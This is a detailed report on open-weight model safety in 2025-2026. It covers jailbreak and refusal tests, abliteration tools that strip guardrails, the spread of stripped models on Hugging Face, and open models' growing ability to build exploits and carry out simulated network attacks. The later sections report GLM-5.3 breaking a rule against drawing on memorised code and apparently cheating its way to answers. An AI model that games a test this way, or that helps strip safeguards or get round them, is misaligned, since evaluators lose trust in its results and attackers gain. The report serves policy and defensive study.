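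CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran the models on its own servers without adding a filter, as a private user might. It tested the American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, with their companies' filters switched on, because the public can't get them any other way. The comparison therefore shows what a user of each model would encounter, but not how much of any American advantage came from better-trained refusals rather than filters.

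The cyber test had 30 requests for help with tasks such as planning an attack or evading security software. Each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI sent the requests first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective on the model being tested. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

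GLM-5.2 was less cautious about biology. It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show how much the answers would help someone.

In another test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The model worked as an agent, using tools over up to 300 turns, and never refused. CAISI took this to mean that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with an attack when nobody states a malicious purpose.

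With only ten tasks, a model that refused as many as 26% of such tasks could plausibly have refused none, by the same calculation as for Cisco's 50 prompts. But the contrast with the 30 requests is hard to explain by chance. Z.ai seems to have trained GLM-5.2 to recognise requests that sound criminal, and exploit development can sound like ordinary security work.

F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, was harsher. It gave GLM-5.2 a security score of 46.58, compared with 93.08 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and cited the model as an example of advanced ability shipped "with no guardrails". CAISI's results show that "no guardrails" is an exaggeration. F5 also scored xAI's Grok 4.3, a closed American model, far lower, at 16.25.

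### Requests for help with terrorism

Cyber and biology tests cover only some of the help a violent person might want. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), which works to stop terrorists using technology, launched a broader test at the United Nations on 1 July 2026. In the pilot, it sent requests for help with terrorist activity to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The models came from developers in the US, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

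The testers asked each question once, in text, with no jailbreak and no follow-up after a refusal. They listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and used 26 of them in the pilot. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. To judge this, the testers ran equivalent searches and compared the model's answer with what a competent person could find in a similar time.

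Changing a request's stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same. A model can't check a user's reasons, and real researchers do ask such questions. But the increase suggests that many refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on what the answer would enable someone to do.

The models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15% of responses, they warned about the danger or began to refuse, but then supplied the material. Simple phrase-matching could count many of these 15% as refusals.

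Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about planning, autonomous operations and avoiding detection. Developers seem to have concentrated on the questions they expected people to ask, a pattern similar to CAISI's finding on GLM-5.2.

Claude, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax came close behind them. The models averaged about 90 responses each, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

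### Nationality, openness or developer effort

A model's nationality looks decisive in CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less important in other tests. The single-prompt attack success rates in Cisco's table average 12.7% for the three Chinese models and 11.2% for the four American ones. In long conversations the averages are 71% and 52%, but that gap depends heavily on Google's Gemma. Without Gemma, the American average rises to 60%.

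Gemma's result may reflect the model's small size rather than the good safety training that Chang and colleagues credit. The version they tested has only 1 billion weights, and a model that small may fail to produce harmful material over a long conversation because it loses track of what the attacker wants. Cisco's study did not separate refusing from being unable to help.

Openness does not work as a general explanation either. In May 2026 Cisco published a follow-up study of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) reports that attacks over several turns succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model. That range is as wide as the one for open-weight models, though all the developers were American. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.1% of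 the time with single prompts and 73.4% over several turns, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 2.2% and 11.2%. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b, at 39.7% in the earlier study, did better than Gemini 3 Pro, but Cisco ran the two studies about six months apart and may have changed the test.

Whether a model is open affects which protections surround it, and DeepSeek's filter made a large difference to R1's results. Testers who compare a closed service with a downloaded model are partly measuring the difference in these protections.

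A developer's work after pre-training appears to matter more than its nationality. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model and published the weights of both, yet R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbroken questions more than twice as often as V3. A model's settings also matter. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst result in Cisco's closed-model study, at 88.3%, but turning on its reasoning mode cut this to 43.5%.

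Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to developers' priorities. They note that Meta tells customers to tailor safety to their own products, and that Mistral says its model has no moderation mechanisms. Both companies' models did badly in long conversations. This explanation is reasonable and would also fit Alibaba's decision to offer a filter separately. But none of these studies measured how much money, staff time or training data each developer devoted to refusals. A company can also work hard on safety and still miss a kind of request, as Z.ai may have done with exploit development.

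### What prompt tests miss when users can edit the weights

All these tests leave the models' weights unchanged. CAISI describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse because it measured only what people could get through prompting. It did not test a copy with its refusals removed. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot included two models stripped of their refusals, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

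Rankings of how well models refuse mean little once someone removes the refusals, and a model's abilities then matter more. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The model's resistance to public jailbreaks does not protect against someone who edits its weights.

The tests are more useful to a business that plans to run a model as released, or to a regulator concerned about what casual users can get from it. But the results apply only to the version tested, so a company that fine-tunes Qwen or GLM for customer service needs to test its own copy.

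## 2025 to mid-2026: Stripped models become easy to make and download

Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can download a copy that someone else has already altered. Such copies have been on Hugging Face since at least 2023. According to *What Does Abliteration Actually Cost*, a developer that year fine-tuned a model on a dataset that left out refusals and published the result. For the next two years, making one still took specialist knowledge. Abliteration was cheap, but using it meant understanding how a model works internally and writing code to change it.

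In late 2025 a programmer released a free tool that automates the removal of guardrails. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked the effect on Hugging Face. People published about 89 new stripped models a month there in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Over those four and a half months, the number of accounts that had published at least one stripped model rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

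The tool accounted for 54% of the 338 new stripped models a month in early 2026. People made the other 155 or so a month in other ways or without naming a tool, and that is still well above the earlier rate. Output would probably have grown without the tool, but more slowly.

### A survey of 8,608 repositories

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is the first large survey of these models. It counts repositories, the pages where people publish a model's files. Sokhansanj used a program to search Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay", and to discard image generators and other models that don't write text. This left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts on 9 September 2025.

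These words show how people advertise a model, not how it behaves. Searching for "roleplay" probably turned up some storytelling models that still refuse dangerous requests, and the search would have missed any stripped model with an uninformative name.

About half the repositories, 4,386, held versions of Meta's Llama. Qwen's share rose from 16.6% of the repositories created before March 2025 to 32.1% of those created later. Using a different method, 10a Labs found a similar shift toward Chinese models, which accounted for 1% of new repositories in early 2024, 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and between 43% and 51% after that. Qwen made up four fifths of the Chinese total.

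10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide availability, and notes that some of the most prolific makers still work mainly on Western models. Sokhansanj adds that Qwen handles many languages well and comes with thorough fine-tuning instructions. The shift doesn't mean that Qwen's refusals are easier to remove.

Sokhansanj then put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. Sokhansanj's preprint, posted a month before the journal article, gave 18.8% and 74.1%, and some later work still cites those figures.

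The most likely reason for the difference is that the judge changed. Both versions used a language model to decide whether each reply complied. For the journal article, Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand and compared several judges with those labels. The type of model used to judge the preprint's replies matched his labels on compliance 89.0% of the time, while GPT-5, the new judge, matched them 99.7%. The published figures, 19.2% and 80.0%, are therefore the ones to use.

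These figures are only partly a before-and-after comparison. The 20 modified models included altered versions of at least three of the five unmodified ones, but Sokhansanj did not test the originals of most of the others. One of the five unmodified models, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of requests, and without it the average for the unmodified models falls to about 14%. Vague or partial answers also counted as compliance.

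Not every request was dangerous, either. More than a quarter tested rules specific to China, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. But compliance with plainly harmful instructions, such as to write a phishing script, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Larger models were no more resistant, and some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as one with 70 billion.

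### The Financial Times and Alice test

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the security company Alice showed that removing a model's guardrails now takes little skill. The FT used a free tool to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to its report, carried by the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered a question about the toxicity of ricin that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

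The report gives examples but no rates, and it doesn't establish whether the technical answers were correct. Two months earlier, Alice had published a more systematic test, *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026). It used the same tool on five models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights and put 110 openly harmful requests to each model before and after altering it. Compliance rose from 5.8% to 98.0%, and an Nvidia model went from refusing every request to refusing none. Altering these models and a sixth took less than an hour in total on one consumer machine.

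Orr counted partial answers as refusals, so the 98.0% figure reflects a stricter standard than Sokhansanj's 80.0%, although the requests were different. Sokhansanj tested models that many people had made by various methods, and their quality varied. The maker of Orr's sixth model had fine-tuned it to be uncensored, but it still refused 43% of the requests until Orr abliterated it as well. Using the tool is therefore likely to be more reliable than downloading a model labeled "uncensored", which may still refuse often. Like Sokhansanj, Orr measured only whether the models complied, not whether their answers would work.

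NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, gave members of Congress a live demonstration of stripped models on Capitol Hill on 22 April 2026. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the centre, was less worried about the information the models provide than about their encouraging tone, which compliance rates do not measure. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), which carries a report by the US broadcaster NPR, Hunter described models cheerfully praising a user's idea of building a bomb, and feared the effect on someone with no other social contact.

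### What the counts measure

NPR also reported the most widely repeated count, that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. By then, according to NCITE, they outnumbered models stripped by other methods. The tool's developer told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) began with 17,104 candidates and, according to 10a Labs, identified about 11,000 as uncensored. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models had tags indicating removed guardrails, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

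| Source | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories matching search words, September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin, Li and colleagues | Models identified as uncensored, 2025 | about 11,000 |
| 10a Labs | Original stripped models, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of stripped models, same period | 8,164 |
| Orr | Models tagged as abliterated, March 2026 | over 4,800 |
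| NCITE, reported by NPR | Abliterated models, 2026 | over 6,000 |
| Tool's developer | Models made with one tool, May 2026 | over 3,500 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models tagged as having no guardrails, July 2026 | over 6,500 |

Much of the spread comes from duplication. After someone publishes a stripped model, other people compress it so it fits on ordinary computers and upload the results separately. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for each original, so a count of repositories can be more than three times the number of distinct models. The ratio is approximate because 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort originals from copies and nobody checked its decisions.

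The developer's figure of 3,500 probably includes copies as well. If the tool accounted for a little over half of the new models between November 2025 and early March 2026, people had made about 800 originals with it by early March. Output would have had to jump sharply again to reach 3,500 originals by May, but 800 originals plus 2.4 copies of each would already total about 2,700.

NCITE's figures show a tenfold rise in abliteration alone, a method researchers described only in 2024. Some people who now abliterate models would previously have fine-tuned them, so the total number of stripped models has grown more slowly. 10a Labs' monthly figures, which cover all methods, show output nearly quadrupling after the tool appeared.

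Download totals are even harder to interpret. In March 2026, Orr reported just over 3.5 million downloads of models tagged as abliterated. Two months later, the tool's developer claimed 13 million for models made with that tool alone. The two figures may cover different tags or periods, since Hugging Face publishes both monthly and all-time downloads. The developer also has an interest in reporting a high number. Sokhansanj's broader set had 43.1 million downloads by September 2025, but a single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million.

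As with ordinary models, download totals don't show how many people use a stripped one. Sokhansanj also found that compressed versions made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of recorded downloads, so many of the copies that add to the repository count are seldom downloaded. The download totals also leave out 837 repositories for which Hugging Face gave no figures, and no count includes models that people strip at home and never upload.

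Published software shows only part of what people build with stripped models. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend a stripped model. It classified 37% as general chatbots, 16% as security tools and 16% as tools for processing documents. It judged a quarter of the projects explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. The projects averaged about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, which suggests that most had few followers.

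New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began several months before the removal tool appeared, while software for running models at home was becoming much simpler. These programmers seem to have cared less about having many stripped models than about having a few that were easy to install.

### Why people make and use them

The tool's developer objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. In the NPR report, the developer compares a model to a search engine and says the companies' rules create "a stifling intellectual climate". The developer also argues that powerful people will use unrestricted models to stay in power if no one else has them.

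Security workers complain that a model that refuses to write attack code is little use for testing a company's defences, because testers need the same kinds of code as attackers. Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It* (2025) blames guardrails for the slow adoption of AI in security work. The investigators at Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when closed models blocked their analysis of a break-in. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, warns about stripped models but accepts that they have legitimate uses in security research and in catching criminals. Hunter suggests that police could use them to simulate terrorist plots.

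Companies have begun to sell to this market. In September 2026, SC Media reported on a service that offers stripped versions of large open-weight models through a web browser, for uses including security testing. Unlike the criminal chatbots of 2023, the service advertised a lawful purpose. Its co-founder said that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them. But the service had no robust identity checks, so it could not reliably tell defenders from attackers.

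Other users want fiction or sexual material that mainstream chatbots won't write. 10a Labs found 92 projects for erotic roleplay and storytelling, most of them small and apparently personal. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, lists privacy among the reasons organisations choose open models. Removing a model's guardrails doesn't make it more private, but it helps when private work triggers refusals, as a novelist's crime scene or a lawyer's evidence might.

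The objection to developers' rules is stronger when those rules impose political censorship. Chinese law requires models to respect "socialist values", and a user elsewhere has no obvious reason to accept a refusal to criticise the Chinese Communist Party. But removing refusals is a crude remedy. The model may discuss a forbidden subject yet still repeat a slanted account it learned in training. The edit also removes refusals that the same user might want to keep. In Orr's test, the edit that stopped the model refusing requests about phishing also stopped it refusing requests about chemical weapons.

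Sokhansanj suggests that developers could reduce demand for stripped models by letting people adjust a model's values to match their own. This might satisfy novelists and political dissidents, but not people who want no limits. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the result.

### What platforms allow, and what removal achieves

Hugging Face does not ban stripped models as a category. According to Stokel-Walker, its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that will answer anything can help with all three, but its maker can say it was not designed for those purposes. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* bases the rules on consent, particularly over what users see and how a model represents real people. Consent has little bearing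 on whether a text model refuses requests. The company can still moderate material outside the listed categories, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

The way a maker describes a model seems to affect whether Hugging Face removes it. In early October 2026 the company removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another stripped version from the same account stayed up, with a form that users had to accept before downloading. Models from other accounts that also advertised hacking stayed up too, so the company did not apply even this distinction consistently. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the decision.

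GitHub, which hosts the removal tool, prohibits direct support for unlawful attacks. It told the FT that it allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security workers. A tool that only removes refusals is clearly allowed under that policy.

When a platform does delete a model, copies often remain. One maker had published 192 stripped models, and other people had uploaded about 1,800 compressed copies of them, which would stay online if the maker's account were deleted. 10a Labs concludes that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce supply, but that maker's models averaged more than nine copies each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. Deleting an obscure model with no copies could make it unavailable to anyone who hadn't already saved it.

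Platforms could have more effect by acting against the accounts that make the copies. Three accounts produced 52% of all the compressed versions, while most makers published only one model. One of the three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. But these accounts mostly run automated conversions, which someone else could repeat. At least one also converts far more ordinary models than stripped ones, so removing it would inconvenience people who aren't trying to evade safeguards.

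Users can also organise to save models that a platform is about to delete. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a 2025 case involving image models. Under pressure from payment companies, another platform announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave their makers a short time before removal. Users downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The developer of the text-model tool is already looking for ways to keep it available in case of a similar ban.

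If every stripped model were taken down, people could still make new ones from the originals, in minutes for the smaller models. But removal would add a step for people who only know how to download a model. The obstacle would be greater for the largest models, because few people have the hardware at home to edit them, and most people who want a stripped version depend on someone else to make or host it.

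## June to October 2026: Open-weight models reach advanced hacking ability

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only with tasks the model is able to do. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, none of the models in its comparison could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints, so even a copy of gpt-oss that never refused would have been bad at hacking. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed a simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August each became the strongest open model at hacking, and they refused almost none of the offensive tasks that testers gave them.

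A model can be useful to criminals without being the best in the world. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that most of the criminal economy could gain a great deal from a private AI agent that helps with many ordinary tasks, and that no single hard task is holding it back. One person could direct a team of agents to break into a network, keep their access and spread to other machines, and no AI company would see it happen. On this view, a weaker model on a private server may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one behind identity checks. The tests of 2026 measured only how far models get with technical tasks in controlled environments.

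### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For each open-weight model, AISI found the leading closed models that did about equally well and counted the months between the release dates. The gap was four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

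The shorter lag comes from a set of 70 separate tasks, each testing a skill such as cryptography or figuring out how a program works without its source code. The tasks range from ones suited to a data analyst with little security training to ones that require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

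The longer lag comes from tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses built in. A model starts with access to one part of the network and has to plan and carry out a whole attack alone. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

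AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or had trouble managing a long task. Seven months also understates how far DeepSeek trails the best models, because on "The Last Ones" V4-Pro scored below a seven-month-old Claude model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

Closed models improve unevenly, so a lag in months doesn't show how much ability separates two models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations defending important software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known and repaired flaws in widely used software. For each flaw, the model has two hours to write an exploit that runs unauthorised code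 on a test machine. Opus 4.6, from February, succeeded on 15 using the intended flaw, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 157.

An open model two months behind in that period could therefore have been a tenth as successful. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

CAISI also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. In its tests, the model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits, well behind Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1%), GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Mythos Preview (57.2%). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent as rivalling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

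ExploitBench, developed largely at Carnegie Mellon University, tests AI models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model receives the repair and a version of V8 that still has the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Software then checks for 16 achievements, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses, so a model can earn a respectable score without producing a complete exploit.

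AISI thinks the lag matters mainly because it gives defenders time. Until an open model catches up, developers of closed models can give people who repair software access to an ability while trying to keep it from everyone else.

### Kimi K3 completes a simulated attack

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation comparing Kimi K3 with American models. They had switched off the filters around the American models, so the results compare ability. The public versions of those models would have refused more requests.

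| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given as a single figure |
| ExploitBench flaws with full code execution, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

The 24% for GLM-5.2 is slightly higher than the 21.4% CAISI published two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between reports mean little. The more informative result is in the last row, where Kimi K3 made partial progress on many flaws but never reached the most serious outcome. The best closed models reached it on about half of the flaws.

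On the range, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. "The Last Ones" is easier than many real targets because nobody is defending it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure the attack could be completed.

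### GLM-5.3 and CAISI's four-month estimate

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of more safety work. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two models share a base. It describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and developing "faster than we expected", but Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. Because the improvement came after pre-training, filtering the pre-training data would have done little to prevent it. This fits the earlier evidence that hacking depends more on general skill than on specialist text.

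In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and placed it about four months behind the best American models. To make such comparisons, CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into one scale. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so that solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one. A lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has about a 91% chance. CAISI then calculates the lag by finding the date when American models reached the same level.

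CAISI measured both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 as about four months behind. The gap stayed about the same over the summer, as an open model made the jump in ability that AISI had been unsure open models would repeat.

### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

On 29 September Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

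On ExploitBench, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Those are rates of 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt is independent, the standard error of that difference is:

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

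The difference is smaller than its standard error of 2.3 points. A 95% range runs from Mythos Preview being about six points better to about three points worse. The test can't distinguish the two models, but it doesn't prove them equal, because the range includes a six-point advantage, which would be large at these rates.

The attempts are not fully independent. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts implies ten at each, and a model that has succeeded on a flaw once is more likely to succeed on it again. If all ten attempts at a flaw always ended the same way, Anthropic would in effect have had 41 observations per model, and the standard error would be about 7.4 points. The actual standard error is probably well below that. Both models faced the same flaws, which cancels some of the uncertainty, and in the runs that Cheng and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution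 at least once on 21 flaws.

Anthropic's second benchmark used 100 tasks drawn from open-source programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four tasks, and Mythos Preview in six. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none, and neither did Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Four successes are limited evidence for that, because if GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 were equally good, all four would still fall to GLM-5.3 about one time in 16. But the zero scores of several other models and the ExploitBench results also support Anthropic's interpretation.

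An Anthropic researcher also gave GLM-5.3 a day with a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack, and Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned published information about Chrome flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These cases show that the models can succeed outside a benchmark, but not how often they do. Security specialists also chose the targets and judged the output.

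### Setting Anthropic's results beside CAISI's

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Tom's Hardware also notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, adds that the study ends with a request for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, and that this request could be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time". CAISI doesn't sell models, but the US government has used its evaluations to advertise American leadership, so CAISI has a reason to stress the gap between American and Chinese models.

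| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Anthropic | 12.2% | Mythos Preview, 13.7% |
| 100 open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview, 6% |
| ExploitBench | CAISI | 61.1% | Best US score, 100% |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | Best US score, 44.4% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in scoring. Vonk explains that Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt, while CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial progress. If each of GLM-5.3's attempts had the same independent 12.2% chance of success, it would succeed at least once in three attempts 32% of the time (1 − 0.878³), and partial credit would raise the score further. Differences in scoring may also mean that CAISI's 61.1% isn't comparable with its July scores.

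The rest comes from the choice of comparison models. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best American models CAISI had tested by September. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so being roughly level with a model from April is much the same as being four months behind.

That was earlier than Anthropic had expected. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in six to twelve months. By Anthropic's own measurements, anyone could download such a model about three months later. In the meantime, according to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

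### GLM-5.3's refusals before and after editing

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with some safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, list systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is certain to come with the downloaded weights.

As released, the model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, according to Vonk. But in simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on which of three simple techniques they used. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Training explains only part of this difference, because two of the techniques need a kind of control over the model that Anthropic's service doesn't give its customers.

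Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" is therefore too strong when a user simply asks the model for help with a crime, but fair when the user is prepared to work around a refusal.

Anthropic also abliterated the model. Tom's Hardware reports that the refusal rate fell to 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Vonk puts the full model's refusal rate at 2% to 12% and says its performance on science questions did not drop.

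Vonk and Tom's Hardware both report that the edit took about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth roughly $4,400, but Vonk gives this figure for GLM-5.3 and Tom's Hardware gives it for the smaller Flash version. If Tom's Hardware is right, editing the full model could have cost more. Vonk also cites an Anthropic estimate that an experienced team would need only about $1,200. These sums are hundreds of times what Arditi and colleagues paid to abliterate a much smaller model in 2024, but very small compared with the cost of developing a model like GLM-5.3. Most users would not have to pay for the edit, since modified copies were online within days of the release.

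### Irregular's test in October

A month later, the AI security company Irregular published results from CyScenarioBench, its set of simulated attacks based on real incidents. In each scenario, a model has to choose a route, complete steps that depend on one another and recover when an approach fails. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular tested the version Z.ai published, which had not been modified to remove refusals, and the model did not refuse any requests.

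Closed models were still far ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The scenarios differed, so the fractions aren't directly comparable, but they would have to differ greatly in difficulty to explain such a gap. Irregular had first seen progress like GLM-5.3's with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. This suggests the lag on long attacks may be closer to eight months than four. AISI had similarly found a longer lag on its ranges than on its short tasks.

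In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, sometimes only to confirm what it had already found. The model reproduced code from memory even when Irregular prohibited it. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by comparison, without much skill at analysis, and this problem could affect other benchmarks.

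ExploitBench and ExploitGym also use public code and known flaws, so memorization may have raised some scores, for closed models as well as open ones. Memorization can't fully explain the browser attack in Anthropic's study, which used flaws nobody had reported. An attacker may not care whether a model memorized a flaw or discovered it, because many real intrusions use known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed.

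### What it costs to run a model this large

The small gpt-oss model runs on a good laptop, but GLM-5.3 needs data-centre equipment. Bansal reports in *First Look* that GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, and GLM-5.3 has the same base. Stored in a common compressed format that uses one byte per weight, the model would take up about 753 gigabytes of memory, plus more to process text. Tom's Hardware's figure of 306 gigabytes is too low, but its suggestion of eight Nvidia H200 chips is realistic, since together they hold about 1,100 gigabytes. The chips would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, or about $30 an hour to rent.

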